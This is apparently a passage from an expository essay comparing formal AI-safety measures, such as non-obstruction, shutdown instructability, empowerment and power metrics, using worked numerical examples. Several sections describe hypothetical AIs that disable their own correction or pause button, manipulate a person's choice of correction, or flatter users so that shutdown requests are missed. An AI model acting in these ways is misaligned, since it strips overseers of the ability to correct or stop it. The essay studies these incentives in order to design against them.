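V_P^pol(P)(on | π_AI) ≥ V_P^pol(P)(off | π_AI), for every P in S.

Each side is the expected result for P, over a period such as a year, when the person pursues P in their own way.

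Suppose a retired teacher is about to switch on an AI companion. She might want to write a memoir, learn Italian or keep up with her friends. The companion is a good editor and a decent language tutor, but it keeps her talking on evenings when she would otherwise have gone out.

| Goal | AI off | AI on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a memoir | 5 | 9 | +4 |
| Learn Italian | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| Keep up with friends | 5 | 3 | −2 |
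| Average | 5 | 6 | +1 |

The average rises, but the AI obstructs the third goal. The average also depends on how each goal is scaled, which was the problem with the pill. Turner's condition compares each goal only with itself, so changing the units doesn't affect the result.

Now suppose the teacher can switch the companion off, and her friendships recover as soon as she does. If friendship is her goal and she switches the companion off after a week, she loses 2/52 of a point and ends the year with 4.96. Turner allows a small margin, so that trivial losses don't count as obstruction. If the margin is 2%, she needs at least 4.9 points, so she has about 18 days to notice the problem and switch the companion off.

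Being correctable is neither necessary nor sufficient for passing the test. An AI that hid, replaced the electricity it had used and later destroyed itself could pass because it would obstruct nobody, even though nobody could correct it. Another AI might accept any correction but fail because it changed the world too quickly for people to make one.

### A hypothetical goal and a real person

Non-obstruction combines the two readings of attainable utility. It treats the goal as hypothetical, as the capability reading does, but keeps the person's actual skill and weaknesses, as the anticipation reading does. The value would be V* if pol always returned an optimal policy, and V^π if S contained only the person's present goal.

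Walking in the hills can stay in S even after Berlin's prisoner stops wanting to go there. But suppose an AI replaces the key to his cell with a keypad and doesn't tell him the code. V* barely changes, because some sequence of buttons would open the door. Under the policy pol(hills), though, he has to guess the code, so the policy's value falls.

For Professor Procrastinate, the result depends on why he puts off the review. When an AI withdraws the invitation, he loses 4 if he would rather garden, and nothing if he already wants to finish the review but can't make himself start.

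Whether sadness counts depends on how the designer defines pol. Suppose the household robot's rudeness leaves its owner sad, and her goal is a productive evening. If pol returns the plan "work all evening" and the calculation assumes she carries it out, she gets 10 whether the robot is on or off. If pol describes how she would actually behave, her result falls from 8.65 to −28.7 and the robot fails. The second version is closer to Turner's, since he meant pol to reflect a person's cognitive abilities.

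Even this version can miss some sadness. Suppose the owner becomes sad, no longer cares about work, and stops working. The test assigns her the goal of working, which restores the motivation that the sadness removed, so her result may hardly change.

Persuasion raises the same problem. A second companion might leave the teacher's evenings free but have a 60% chance of talking her out of seeing her friends. If it succeeds, she gets 1 for friendship instead of 5. If the calculation assumes she follows pol(friends) all year, the value stays at 5 and the companion passes. If pol includes her susceptibility to persuasion, the value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 and the companion fails.

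Turner intended the second result. He classed manipulative AI as obstructive because it tricks people into outcomes they wouldn't endorse on reflection. In his example, someone asks an AI for help buying shoes and ends up with blue ones, regardless of what they wanted at first. The AI has obstructed most of the preferences that person could have had.

Including susceptibility makes good arguments count as well as bad ones. If an AI reasons with the man who will do anything to get his aunt's house, and he gives up the plan, his result for that goal falls, so the AI has obstructed him if the goal is in S. Turner was willing to leave torture out of S, and this goal could be left out too, but someone has to decide which goals to exclude. For the goals that remain, the test measures a change of mind against the old goal, which risks lock-in.

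### Objections to the test

One commenter thought that the definition left most of the difficulty in specifying pol, a function that takes any goal and returns what a particular human would do with it. Nobody has such a function, and Turner agreed that nobody can compute one. He offered non-obstruction as a way to think about what people want from AI, not as a rule for an AI to follow, just as Kepler's laws are not a method of getting to the moon. Others have since put such functions to practical use. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), for example, includes an assumed one in the AI's model of the world. In designs like that, an error in pol could do real damage.

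A critic who wrote a longer response to Turner explained how. If the AI's version of pol is too competent, the AI can leave people where a mistake would be disastrous, because pol never makes one. Suppose an AI offers a plan worth 10 if the person makes no mistakes and −100 otherwise, and the person would get 5 without the AI. With a perfect pol, the plan scores 10, so the AI passes. But if the person has a 10% chance of making a mistake, the plan is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. The plan is worth more than 5, and so is not obstructive, only when the chance of a mistake is below about 4.5%.

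The same critic argued that non-obstruction can lock in goals that are already well served. Without the AI, people might rush to remake the world around some narrow aim, which in the critic's example was a paradise for lovers of 1980s hairstyles. People with many similar goals might make this mistake, so the values with the AI off could be 20 for the hairstyle goal and 2 for each of two others. Non-obstruction would allow an AI that changed these values to 21, 2 and 2 but rule out one that changed them to 19, 12 and 12, although most people would surely prefer the second. The AI might even have to secure the 20 before anyone noticed the mistake, because people who noticed would abandon the hairstyle paradise.

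Turner accepted that the condition requires improvement without losers and that designers can do better. He doubted that the values would be so uneven, since people can find reasonable ways to pursue most goals. He also thought an AI could help with opposite goals at once, for instance by giving someone a lot of money and shutting itself off. The two agreed that a small margin, such as the 2% used for the teacher, would handle the likely cases. It would let people spend a few thousand years thinking before committing themselves, if the delay reduced what they could achieve by less than 2%.

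Even with the margin, the AI that offers 19, 12 and 12 still fails, since it would need 19.6 on the first goal. A percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If we add 100 to every value, the same drop, now from 120 to 119, is less than 1%. Turner's original condition didn't have this problem.

In the critic's next example, people can't yet tell whether they want P or Q, and their present plan achieves 100 for Q but only 40 for P. An AI could point out the difference and suggest a plan that gives 99 for Q and 90 for P. If the two goals are equally likely, the expected result rises from 70 to 94.5. Strict non-obstruction forbids the AI to mention this plan, because the result for Q would fall by 1. The margin would permit this loss but not a drop to 90 for Q, even though people would still do better on average.

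Turner replied that an example like this doesn't count against a conceptual tool. The critic answered that the condition must rule something out if it means anything, and that here it rules out good advice. The critic seems right about the strict condition. Turner's reply holds only if the condition is used to understand AI and not to choose between designs.

The critic also tried comparing the AI with people who have no AI but know everything it knows. These people would choose the better plan themselves, so the advice would no longer count as a loss. But the critic came to doubt this fix because it assumes knowledge that people don't have. The AI could then leave them with options that only an expert could use.

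Another commenter pointed to a regress in the "off" baseline. If an AI fails to start, people may restart it or switch on a copy. Suppose the teacher has a 99% chance of doing so. The off value for friendship is then 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 5 = 3.02, and the companion's 3 is within the margin. The companion passes because, even in the off baseline, the teacher almost always ends up with the companion or a copy of it running.

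Turner proposed reading "off" sensibly, as what people would do with their own powers over a limited time, such as a month. A similar problem arises with other AI systems. If a different AI would otherwise destroy the world, an AI that kills everyone leaves nobody worse off than the baseline does. Turner called this baseline badly chosen and suggested using an ordinary state of affairs instead, such as the early 21st century.

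A fixed baseline also guards against gradual losses. Turner imagined companies switching on one system after another to maximise clicks on adverts, each making people slightly less able to pursue their own goals. Suppose there were fifty systems, and each reduced what people could still achieve by 1.5%. Every system would pass a test that allowed a 2% loss from the moment before it was switched on, but together they would leave people with 0.985⁵⁰, or about 47%, of their original ability. If the test instead measured losses from before the first system, the second would fail, because the combined loss would already be about 3%.

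### What shutdown can guarantee

Carey and Everitt (2023) prove some of Turner's claims in *Human Control*. They study an AI that a person can ask to shut down, such as a chatbot whose training rewards it for keeping people talking. The chatbot first chooses how to steer the conversation, which may affect the person's request H, where H = 0 is a request to shut down. It then decides how to respond, and might open a new chat window instead of stopping. S = 0 means that the AI and any other AI systems it has created have shut down. U is the person's utility, where 0 is neutral.

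Carey and Everitt call an AI "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The AI always shuts down on request, including in situations where the person would not in fact have asked.
- Vigilance: the person asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the AI continue would be worse for them than stopping it. The AI has to behave in a way that keeps this true.
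- Caution: E[U] is at least 0 if the AI shuts down.

Such an AI can't leave the person with a negative expected utility. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks the AI to stop, and an obedient AI does. At other times the AI either stops or does something at least as good. The expected utility is therefore at least as high as shutdown would give, and caution ensures that shutdown would give 0 or more.

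For example, suppose a conversation is worth 4 on half of all days and −6 on the other half, and shutdown is worth 0. A person who always stops the bad conversations averages 2. If the chatbot ignores shutdown requests, the average is −1. If its flattery makes the person miss a third of the bad days, the average is 1. That chatbot still does more good than harm, but it fails the vigilance condition, and more effective flattery could bring the average below zero.

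Carey and Everitt then ask what happens if the person's goals change. They pair each new utility function with the behaviour that goes with it, which serves the same purpose as pol. An AI is non-obstructive if, for every pair, the person does at least as well with it as with shutdown. They prove that an AI obeys and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change that doesn't make the person less vigilant. One direction of the proof shows that if the AI might ignore even one request, there is a possible person for whom being ignored is so bad that shutdown would have been better.

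This result distinguishes an AI that follows instructions from one that correctly guesses what a person wants. An AI could manipulate someone and ignore what they ask, yet still work out what they want and stop at the right moments. Carey and Everitt call an AI that stops when it should "shutdown aligned". Such an AI may serve the person's actual values well, but if the person simply wants to be obeyed, the manipulative version scores −1 and shutdown scores 0. Carey and Everitt conclude that instructability does more to preserve a person's autonomy.

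Carey and Everitt also say that instructability implies "avoidance of user harm", but the guarantee covers only the net result. An instructable AI can still influence someone's mood or preferences if it also does enough good. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A robot could make its owner sad, a harm of 37.35 each evening, and still pass by bringing her benefits of 40. It would fail if the sadness left her too listless to ask for shutdown when she should.

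Carey and Everitt's baseline is shutting the AI down after its first move, while Turner's is never having switched it on. Suppose an AI takes over someone's finances so thoroughly that letting it continue is worth −10 and stopping it is worth −50. It is non-obstructive by Carey and Everitt's definition because continuing beats shutdown, so only the caution condition excludes it. If the person would have had 5 without the AI, Turner's comparison is enough to exclude it.

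*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates the three conditions in a more general setting and shows that corrigibility and net benefit are logically independent. An AI can respond to every correction and still do harm, or be beneficial while accepting no correction. This result is compatible with the earlier guarantee, which requires the AI to be cautious as well as obedient and the person to be vigilant.

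Vigilance and caution are hard to build in because both refer to the person's true utility. If designers knew that utility, they could tell the AI to maximise it and would have much less need for instructions. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations. To help people stay vigilant, AI systems could debate the merits of a plan. AUP or rewards for future tasks could encourage caution. But the theorem requires vigilance with certainty, and Carey and Everitt expect some existing methods to fall short.

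### Manipulating the person who makes the correction

Turner later examined why an AI might interfere with correction. In his model, an AI moves among three places, A, B and C, for ten steps and earns a reward that depends only on where it ends up. A person is about to correct it, after which it will go to A, but the AI can disable the correction at the start.

Let the rewards be 2 at A, 5 at B and 9 at C. The AI earns 2 if it accepts the correction and 9 if it disables the correction. Accepting is the uniquely best choice only if A already has the highest reward, and in that case the correction changes nothing. If we shuffle the three rewards among the places, accepting is uniquely best at most one time in three, and less often with more places. For the AI to be willing to accept a correction towards any of the places, all the rewards must be equal, and then it has no reason to do anything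 in particular.

Designers could add a bonus for being corrected. With a bonus of 10, accepting correction is worth 12 and disabling is still worth 9. But if the person wasn't planning to correct the AI, the AI now has a reason to trick them into doing so.

The incentive changes again if the correction depends on what the AI does beforehand. Suppose the effort of disabling the correction lowers the AI's reward by 0.5, while the effort of convincing the person that C is the right place lowers it by 0.1. Disabling gives 8.5 and persuasion gives 8.9, so the AI leaves the switch alone and persuades the person. An inspector who checked only whether the AI allowed correction would find nothing wrong. Turner argues that, in general, the more the AI can affect which correction it receives, the weaker its reason to resist and the stronger its reason to manipulate.

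Turner proposed measuring this by how much the person's policy determines the AI's later policy, in bits of information. If the person can install any of four policies and each choice takes effect, the score is 2 bits. If the AI steers the person towards the same policy every time, the score is 0. On his account, honest persuasion doesn't lower the score, because people can ignore a true argument if they try, so those who like red shoes, for example, still buy red ones. But an AI that did the opposite of whatever the person asked could also score 2 bits, and Turner warned that it would be unsafe to have a clever AI optimise the measure.

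He has since added the more basic caution that treating a reward function as an AI's goal misunderstands how training works. The fractions in his model describe ideal reward maximisers, and a trained system may not behave like one.

Later work tries to remove the incentive to resist. *Corrigibility Transformation* presents a way to make nearly any goal corrigible without losing performance. It uses predictions of the reward the AI would get if it could prevent updates to its goal without penalty. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) keeps the requirement that an AI not try to prevent shutdown requests, but drops an earlier requirement that it not try to cause them. An AI whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it. Non-obstruction would permit this, since persuading people to prevent a catastrophe leaves them no worse off for almost any goal they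 might have.

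## AI systems built to protect people's power

Turner didn't intend for an AI to calculate non-obstruction, but other researchers have written people's abilities directly into an AI's reward. To do so, they have to choose between the capability and anticipation readings.

### Leaving the key for the next agent

AUP and the future-tasks reward both track what the AI itself could still achieve. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, wanted an agent to consider everyone else who uses the same space. Their agent collects its own reward r₁ while it works, and in the step that ends its task it receives

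α₁ r₁(s, a, s′) + γ α₂ Σ_V P(V) V(s′).

Here s′ is the state in which the agent leaves the world. Each V is a value function for someone who may act there afterwards, and P(V) is its probability. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ weight the agent's own reward and other people's prospects, respectively.

The formula can follow either reading, because the designer can supply optimal value functions or forecasts of what people will actually achieve.

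The researchers tested the idea in a grid inspired by the game Minecraft. To make a box, an agent needs wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory. In one experiment, a caring agent shared the grid with a neighbour that followed a fixed routine. Because both worked at the same time, the caring agent received α₂ times the neighbour's reward at every step, with α₁ = 1.

| α₂ | Caring agent's own total | Neighbour's total | What the caring agent does |
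|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | Leaves with the key |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | Returns the key on its way out |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | Lets the neighbour use the key first |

The caring agent loses 1 by returning the key and spares the neighbour a loss of 90, so returning it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90. By waiting, the agent loses 8 more and spares the neighbour a loss of 8, so waiting is worthwhile only when α₂ exceeds 1. When the agents worked one after the other, a high α₂ led the caring agent to carry extra wood to the factory, even though the next agent could have fetched it with no greater loss.

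A more cautious version replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so the agent gets no credit for improvements. In a grid where several agents want to play with a doll, the original reward led the caring agent to move the doll closer to most of them. Under the cautious version, the caring agent left the doll in place, because moving it would have made things worse for one of them.

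The score in the sad person's case depends on which value functions the designer chose. A robot that leaves its owner sad instead of cheerful loses α₂ × 37.35, before discounting, if V forecasts behaviour and s′ records mood, but it loses nothing if V is optimal.

The man who takes the pill is a harder case. The pill lowers the value by 7 under his old goal and raises it by 6 under his new one, so with equal weights the sum changes by 0.5 × (−7) + 0.5 × 6 = −0.5. If the old goal's weight is below 6/13, or about 46%, the pill counts as an improvement. The cautious version ignores the gain and counts a loss of 3.5 at equal weights. Both figures require a common scale, which the two goals lack. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales, and they leave open how to obtain a realistic distribution over value functions.

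### Counting what actions can change

A designer can avoid both goals and scales by measuring control. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a quantity they called empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can determine later states. For a sequence of actions A and the state S_T that follows T steps later,

E(s) = max over p(A) of I(A; S_T), where I(A; S_T) = H(S_T) − H(S_T | A).

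H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The mutual information I is therefore how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the final state. Someone who can choose among eight rooms has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment, and locking four of the rooms leaves 2 bits. Someone with eight buttons that all ring the same bell has 0 bits.

The distribution p(A) weights the actions in whatever proportions give the highest information, so it doesn't predict what the person will do. The formula also contains no goals, so a change of goal alone can't alter the result. The sad person has three options in either mood, so their empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, before and after they cheer up. A pill that changes only what the man wants also has a measured impact of zero.

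Empowerment resembles the capability reading but weights all outcomes equally. When the phone's battery dies, the sad person's V* stays the same, but their empowerment drops to 1 bit. It would drop by the same amount if the office closed.

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) added an estimate of the person's empowerment to a robot's reward so that the robot could help without guessing the person's goal. In their simulation, heavy blocks surround a person on all four sides, and the robot can move the blocks. Over 100 trials with random goals, they compared this robot with robots that inferred the goal from the person's movements.

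| Robot's method | Person reaches the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two wrong candidates | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treats every space as a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

When goal inference failed, the robot had put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the robot no further evidence, and neither moved again. The robot that increased empowerment avoided this problem but took longer. Du and colleagues also had real people land a simulated spacecraft, and they landed more successfully with help from an assistant that used a rough substitute for empowerment.

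The later paper *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) does take predicted behaviour into account. It uses "effective empowerment", which calculates mutual information from people's own policies instead of taking the maximum. For Turner's sad person, this is 0.57 bits in the sad mood and 0.61 in the cheerful one, so cheering up counts as a small gain. But the measure can also change in the wrong direction when mood improves. If the person became so motivated that they worked on 99% of evenings and watched Netflix on the rest, it would fall to 0.08 bits, because when each action has only one possible result, effective empowerment measures how unpredictable a person is.

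Yang and colleagues used the measure to study bystanders in 400 small generated grids, where an assistant learned to help one user while another person pursued goals nearby. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, the trained assistant reduced the bystander's effective empowerment in 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on its abilities and training. Both extremes came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps. The highest rate came from one that inferred the user's goal, and the lowest from one that maximised the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues suggest that the latter had less reason to stop the bystander because its empowerment calculation already assumed the bystander would move at random.

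In 106 grids where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander, rewarding the assistant for both people's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user achieved less under this joint reward.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to writing and programming assistants. A language model estimates how likely the next words are, and the assistant learns to write the longest stretch of text whose combined probability stays above a threshold. If the next four words have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4, the running product is 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.34. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant writes three words and leaves the fourth to the person. The aim is to automate boilerplate and leave design decisions to people, but this depends on how well the model predicts which words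 the person would have chosen without much thought.

### Power as the number of goals within reach

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) reintroduces goals without requiring a robot to know which one a person has. The robot considers many possible goals, predicts how well the person would do at each, and tries to keep the total high. Like Turner's human policy function, this combines hypothetical goals with realistic behaviour, but Heitzig and Potham also specify how the robot predicts that behaviour.

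A goal g is a set of states that someone might want to bring about, and reaching one of them pays 1. In the simplest case, with no discounting, the value of a goal is therefore the probability of achieving it, so all goals share a scale from 0 to 1. The robot first estimates how good each action would look to a person with goal g. It assumes that the person has fixed expectations about other people, which include social norms, and expects the worst from the robot unless the robot has ruled it out by a commitment. Writing Q for these estimates, the robot predicts the person's policy as

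π(s, g) = ν π⁰(s, g) + (1 − ν) softmax_β Q(s, g, ·).

With probability ν, the person follows a habit π⁰. Otherwise they choose by a softmax rule, which favours actions that look better. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person picks the best action more reliably.

The robot then calculates V^e(s, g), the chance that the person would achieve g given everyone's predicted behaviour and the robot's own policy. For the other people it averages over their possible goals. The person's power is

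W = log₂ X, where X = Σ_g V^e(s, g)^ζ.

With ζ above 1, the measure gives more weight to outcomes a person can reliably bring about. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2. At that value, someone who can bring about either of two outcomes with certainty has X = 2, or 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has X = 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or 0 bits.

The measure responds to a change in behaviour even when the options stay the same. Suppose a woman might want to work, see friends, exercise or watch Netflix this evening, and she can do any of them. When cheerful, she does whatever her goal requires, so X = 4 and her power is 2 bits. When sad, she has an 80% chance of turning on Netflix out of habit, whatever her goal. She would still succeed at watching Netflix, but her chance of achieving each of the other goals is 0.2. So X = 1 + 3 × 0.2² = 1.12, and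 her power is 0.16 bits. Under the capability reading, she can achieve every goal for certain in either mood, so her empowerment stays at 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham's measure falls by 1.84 bits when she is sad. Like non-obstruction, it would miss a mood that only stopped her from wanting to work.

Changing the man's goal doesn't change his power as the robot measures it, provided he would be as good at pursuing each goal as before. The robot doesn't take into account which goal he actually has, so after the pill it still evaluates both how he would pursue safety and how he would pursue the house. It also fails to detect the danger to his aunt, because it predicts his behaviour by averaging over goals he might have, and that average hasn't changed.

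### Menus, norms and other people

Heitzig and Potham analyzed what the robot would do in several situations, including one where it chooses how many options to offer a person. If each option achieves a different goal and the person chooses by the softmax rule, the best number is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is about six for β = 2 and ζ = 2. The person has 0.63 bits of power with two options and 1.09 with six, but only 0.65 with twenty, because they so often pick the wrong one. Empowerment would keep rising, to 4.3 bits for twenty options. Taking options away can therefore increase a person's power by Heitzig and Potham's measure, but not under the capability reading.

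The robot also has a reason to make its behaviour predictable. Suppose it can do task A or task B, and a person has two buttons. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to the labels, a fully rational person can get either task and has 1 bit of power. If it leaves them unlabelled, the person has to guess, and X = 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2, which is −1 bit of power. The robot follows social norms for a similar reason. If people expect others to drive on the right, the robot predicts that they will drive on the right themselves, and it does the same to avoid collisions that would reduce their power.

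To combine different people's power, the robot calculates

U = −(Σ_h X_h^(−ξ))^η

at each moment, where h runs over everyone involved, and then adds up the discounted values of U over time. The parameter ξ protects people with little power. An η above 1 makes the robot prefer steady power to a lean period followed by a rich one.

Heitzig and Potham choose ξ = 1 so that no gain to another person can make up for taking away someone's last choice between two options. But gains to several people together can make up for it. Take η = 1 and three people with two options each, so U = −(1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2) = −1.5. If the robot leaves one of them with a single option and gives the other two eight options each, U = −(1 + 1/8 + 1/8) = −1.25, which is better. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, their successor paper from August 2026, proves that the protection holds against gains to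 k other people if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person against gains to everyone else on Earth would therefore require a ξ of about 33.

The robot may also mislead people. In one example, two people each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each has a 3/4 chance of achieving their goal. If only one does, that person's chance is 1/3 and the other succeeds for certain. If neither does, each has a 1/6 chance. When both predict each other correctly, exactly one of them cooperates. With ζ = 2 and ξ = η = 1, this gives U = −(1 + 9) = −10. If the robot convinces each that the other won't cooperate, both cooperate, and U rises to −3.6. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the gap between what people believe about each other and how they will behave.

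Their experiment was much simpler. A person in a small grid wanted to reach a square behind a locked door, and the robot treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This shows that a robot can learn a useful sequence of actions without knowing the person's goal. The experiment didn't test the parts of the theory about habits, norms or several people, and it didn't include changes in mood.

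The 2026 paper derives the logarithm of the sum from seven axioms, such as that adding an unreachable goal changes nothing and that power in two unrelated situations adds up. It also allows any model that predicts behaviour for each goal, instead of requiring the equations above. It suggests, among other things, weighting goals by how likely the person is to have them. That would make the AI more helpful, but it would bring back the problem of the prisoner who takes up chess. Suppose he can't reach the hills but can certainly play chess, and the two goals start with equal weights. If the AI learns that he now wants only chess, X rises from 0.5 to 1, so his measured power increases by one bit even though the door is still locked.

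### Beliefs about the off switch

Aran Nayebi's framework in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* relies less on predicting people. Its AI has five rewards: deferring to a person, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task. The weights ensure that the task never outranks safety. The impact part extends AUP to an AI that can't see the whole state of the world:

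BeliefAUP = (1/k) Σ_i | E_{S~b∅}[u_i(S)] − E_{S~b′}[u_i(S)] |.

Each of the k auxiliary functions u_i gives a state S a score from 0 to 1. The distribution b′ represents the AI's beliefs about the state after it acts, and b∅ represents the beliefs it would have if it did nothing for one step. Suppose a robot can't see whether the cable to its off switch runs behind a cabinet. It thinks the switch will work with probability 0.95 if it leaves the cabinet alone and 0.70 if it moves it. If there is one other auxiliary function and its expected score doesn't change, the penalty for moving the cabinet is 0.25/2 = 0.125.

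"Belief" here refers to hidden facts about the world, such as the cable. The comparison looks only one step ahead and doesn't forecast how people will live afterwards. An auxiliary function can still measure ability. One of Nayebi's examples is the highest probability, across everything the surroundings might do, that the AI gets switched off within a set number of steps. This measures other people's ability to stop the AI.

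Nayebi's penalty counts the owner's sadness only if the designer includes an auxiliary function for her mood. It then works better than ordinary AUP, which gave the household robot a penalty of only about 0.02 because the robot could have cheered her up again. Nayebi's formula measures the state itself, so if a rude answer lowers the chance that she is cheerful from 0.9 to 0.2, the penalty with three auxiliary functions is 0.7/3, or about 0.23. Cheering her up by the same amount would incur the same penalty, though. The man's change of goal would also need its own auxiliary function. Nayebi includes one that protects the AI's own values from change, but none for the person's values.

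Theorem 1 covers a single round, in which the AI proposes an action and a person may switch it off. Nayebi proves that an AI with these rewards always waits for approval, leaves the off switch as usable as it was, tells the truth and incurs no impact penalty. The result holds however irrational the person is. Nayebi must assume vigilance, Carey and Everitt's condition that the person uses the switch when they should, to prove that the AI also does the person no harm on balance.

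Theorem 2 allows for errors in the learned rewards and in the AI's planning. The probability of a safety failure is at most C × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model), where ε_ctrl is the planning error, ε_model is the reward error, and C is the sum of the inverses of three safety margins. If each margin is 0.5, the planning error is 0.002 and the reward error is 0.001, the bound is 6 × 0.006, or 3.6%.

Theorem 3 extends the bound to many rounds, but only if each margin exceeds 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where B is the largest total reward possible in one round and γ is the discount factor. Given how Nayebi defines the weights, the smallest margin is always less than B/4, so the theorem applies only when γ is below 1/9. An AI that discounts so steeply hardly considers anything more than a step ahead, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover a slow decline in someone's mood or a gradual change of goal.

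### When the model of the person is wrong

| Method | Owner becomes sad | Man's goal changes | What the AI must know about behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Be Considerate* | Loss if V forecasts behaviour, none if V is optimal | Depends on the weights of the two goals | How others will act, or could best act, and how likely each case is |
| Empowerment | No change | No change | Only what people's actions can lead to |
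| Effective empowerment | May rise or fall | Changes if his actions become more or less predictable | What people will do |
| Heitzig and Potham | Loss if she would fail at more goals | No change | How people would pursue every goal, including habits and norms |
| Belief-based AUP | Counts only if listed | Counts only if listed | Nothing for deference; for net benefit, that people will use the switch |

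A method that needs to know more about behaviour can go wrong in more ways. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that if the distribution in *Be Considerate* is wrong, designers may believe that a policy protects people's wellbeing when it doesn't. Empowerment avoids mistakes about people's choices, but an AI that uses it will act as if a person can handle any number of options.

In Heitzig and Potham's method, the reward comes from the model, so an optimistic model makes the AI look successful. Suppose the AI thinks a person's β is 4 when it is really 2. It will offer about 54 options and calculate that the person has 3.8 bits of power. The person will usually choose wrongly and have only −0.3 bits, when six options would have given them 1.09. Underestimating β does less damage in this example, since an AI that thinks β is 1 will offer two options and leave the person with 0.63 bits. Heitzig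 and Potham call the optimistic error "wishful thinking" and worry that training could produce it. They have the AI favour high-scoring actions without always taking the highest-scoring one, partly because the measure may miss something important about power.

Pessimism is more harmful when an AI decides whether to take something away. When the woman with the Netflix habit is sad, closing the office reduces X from 1.12 to 1.08, a loss of 0.05 bits, compared with 0.42 bits when she is cheerful. Squaring the probabilities widens the gap, because an option she would use successfully one time in five adds only 1/25 to the total. As with Professor Procrastinate, underestimating someone can justify removing the options that would have shown the estimate was too low.

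Heitzig and Potham show that their equations for a person's behaviour can have several solutions, so there may be more than one correct model of that person. In a pessimistic solution, the person sees little value in the better action and often neglects it, which keeps its value low. In an optimistic one, the person expects that action to turn out well and takes it often enough that it does. The AI then has to choose between self-fulfilling forecasts.

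Errors in predicting people's behaviour can also affect whether they can stop the AI. The 2026 paper describes an AI that can disable its own pause button. The person's power is 100 while the AI is running and 90 while it is paused, and having the button adds a little. With γ = 0.99, the AI leaves the button on only if it expects the person to press it on fewer than about one step in eleven. If the person would press it on 5% of steps but the AI's model predicts 15%, the AI disables the button, and the person can no longer pause it to correct the model. Nayebi's AI doesn't make this calculation, because it puts keeping the switch usable ahead of its task, however often it expects people to press the switch.
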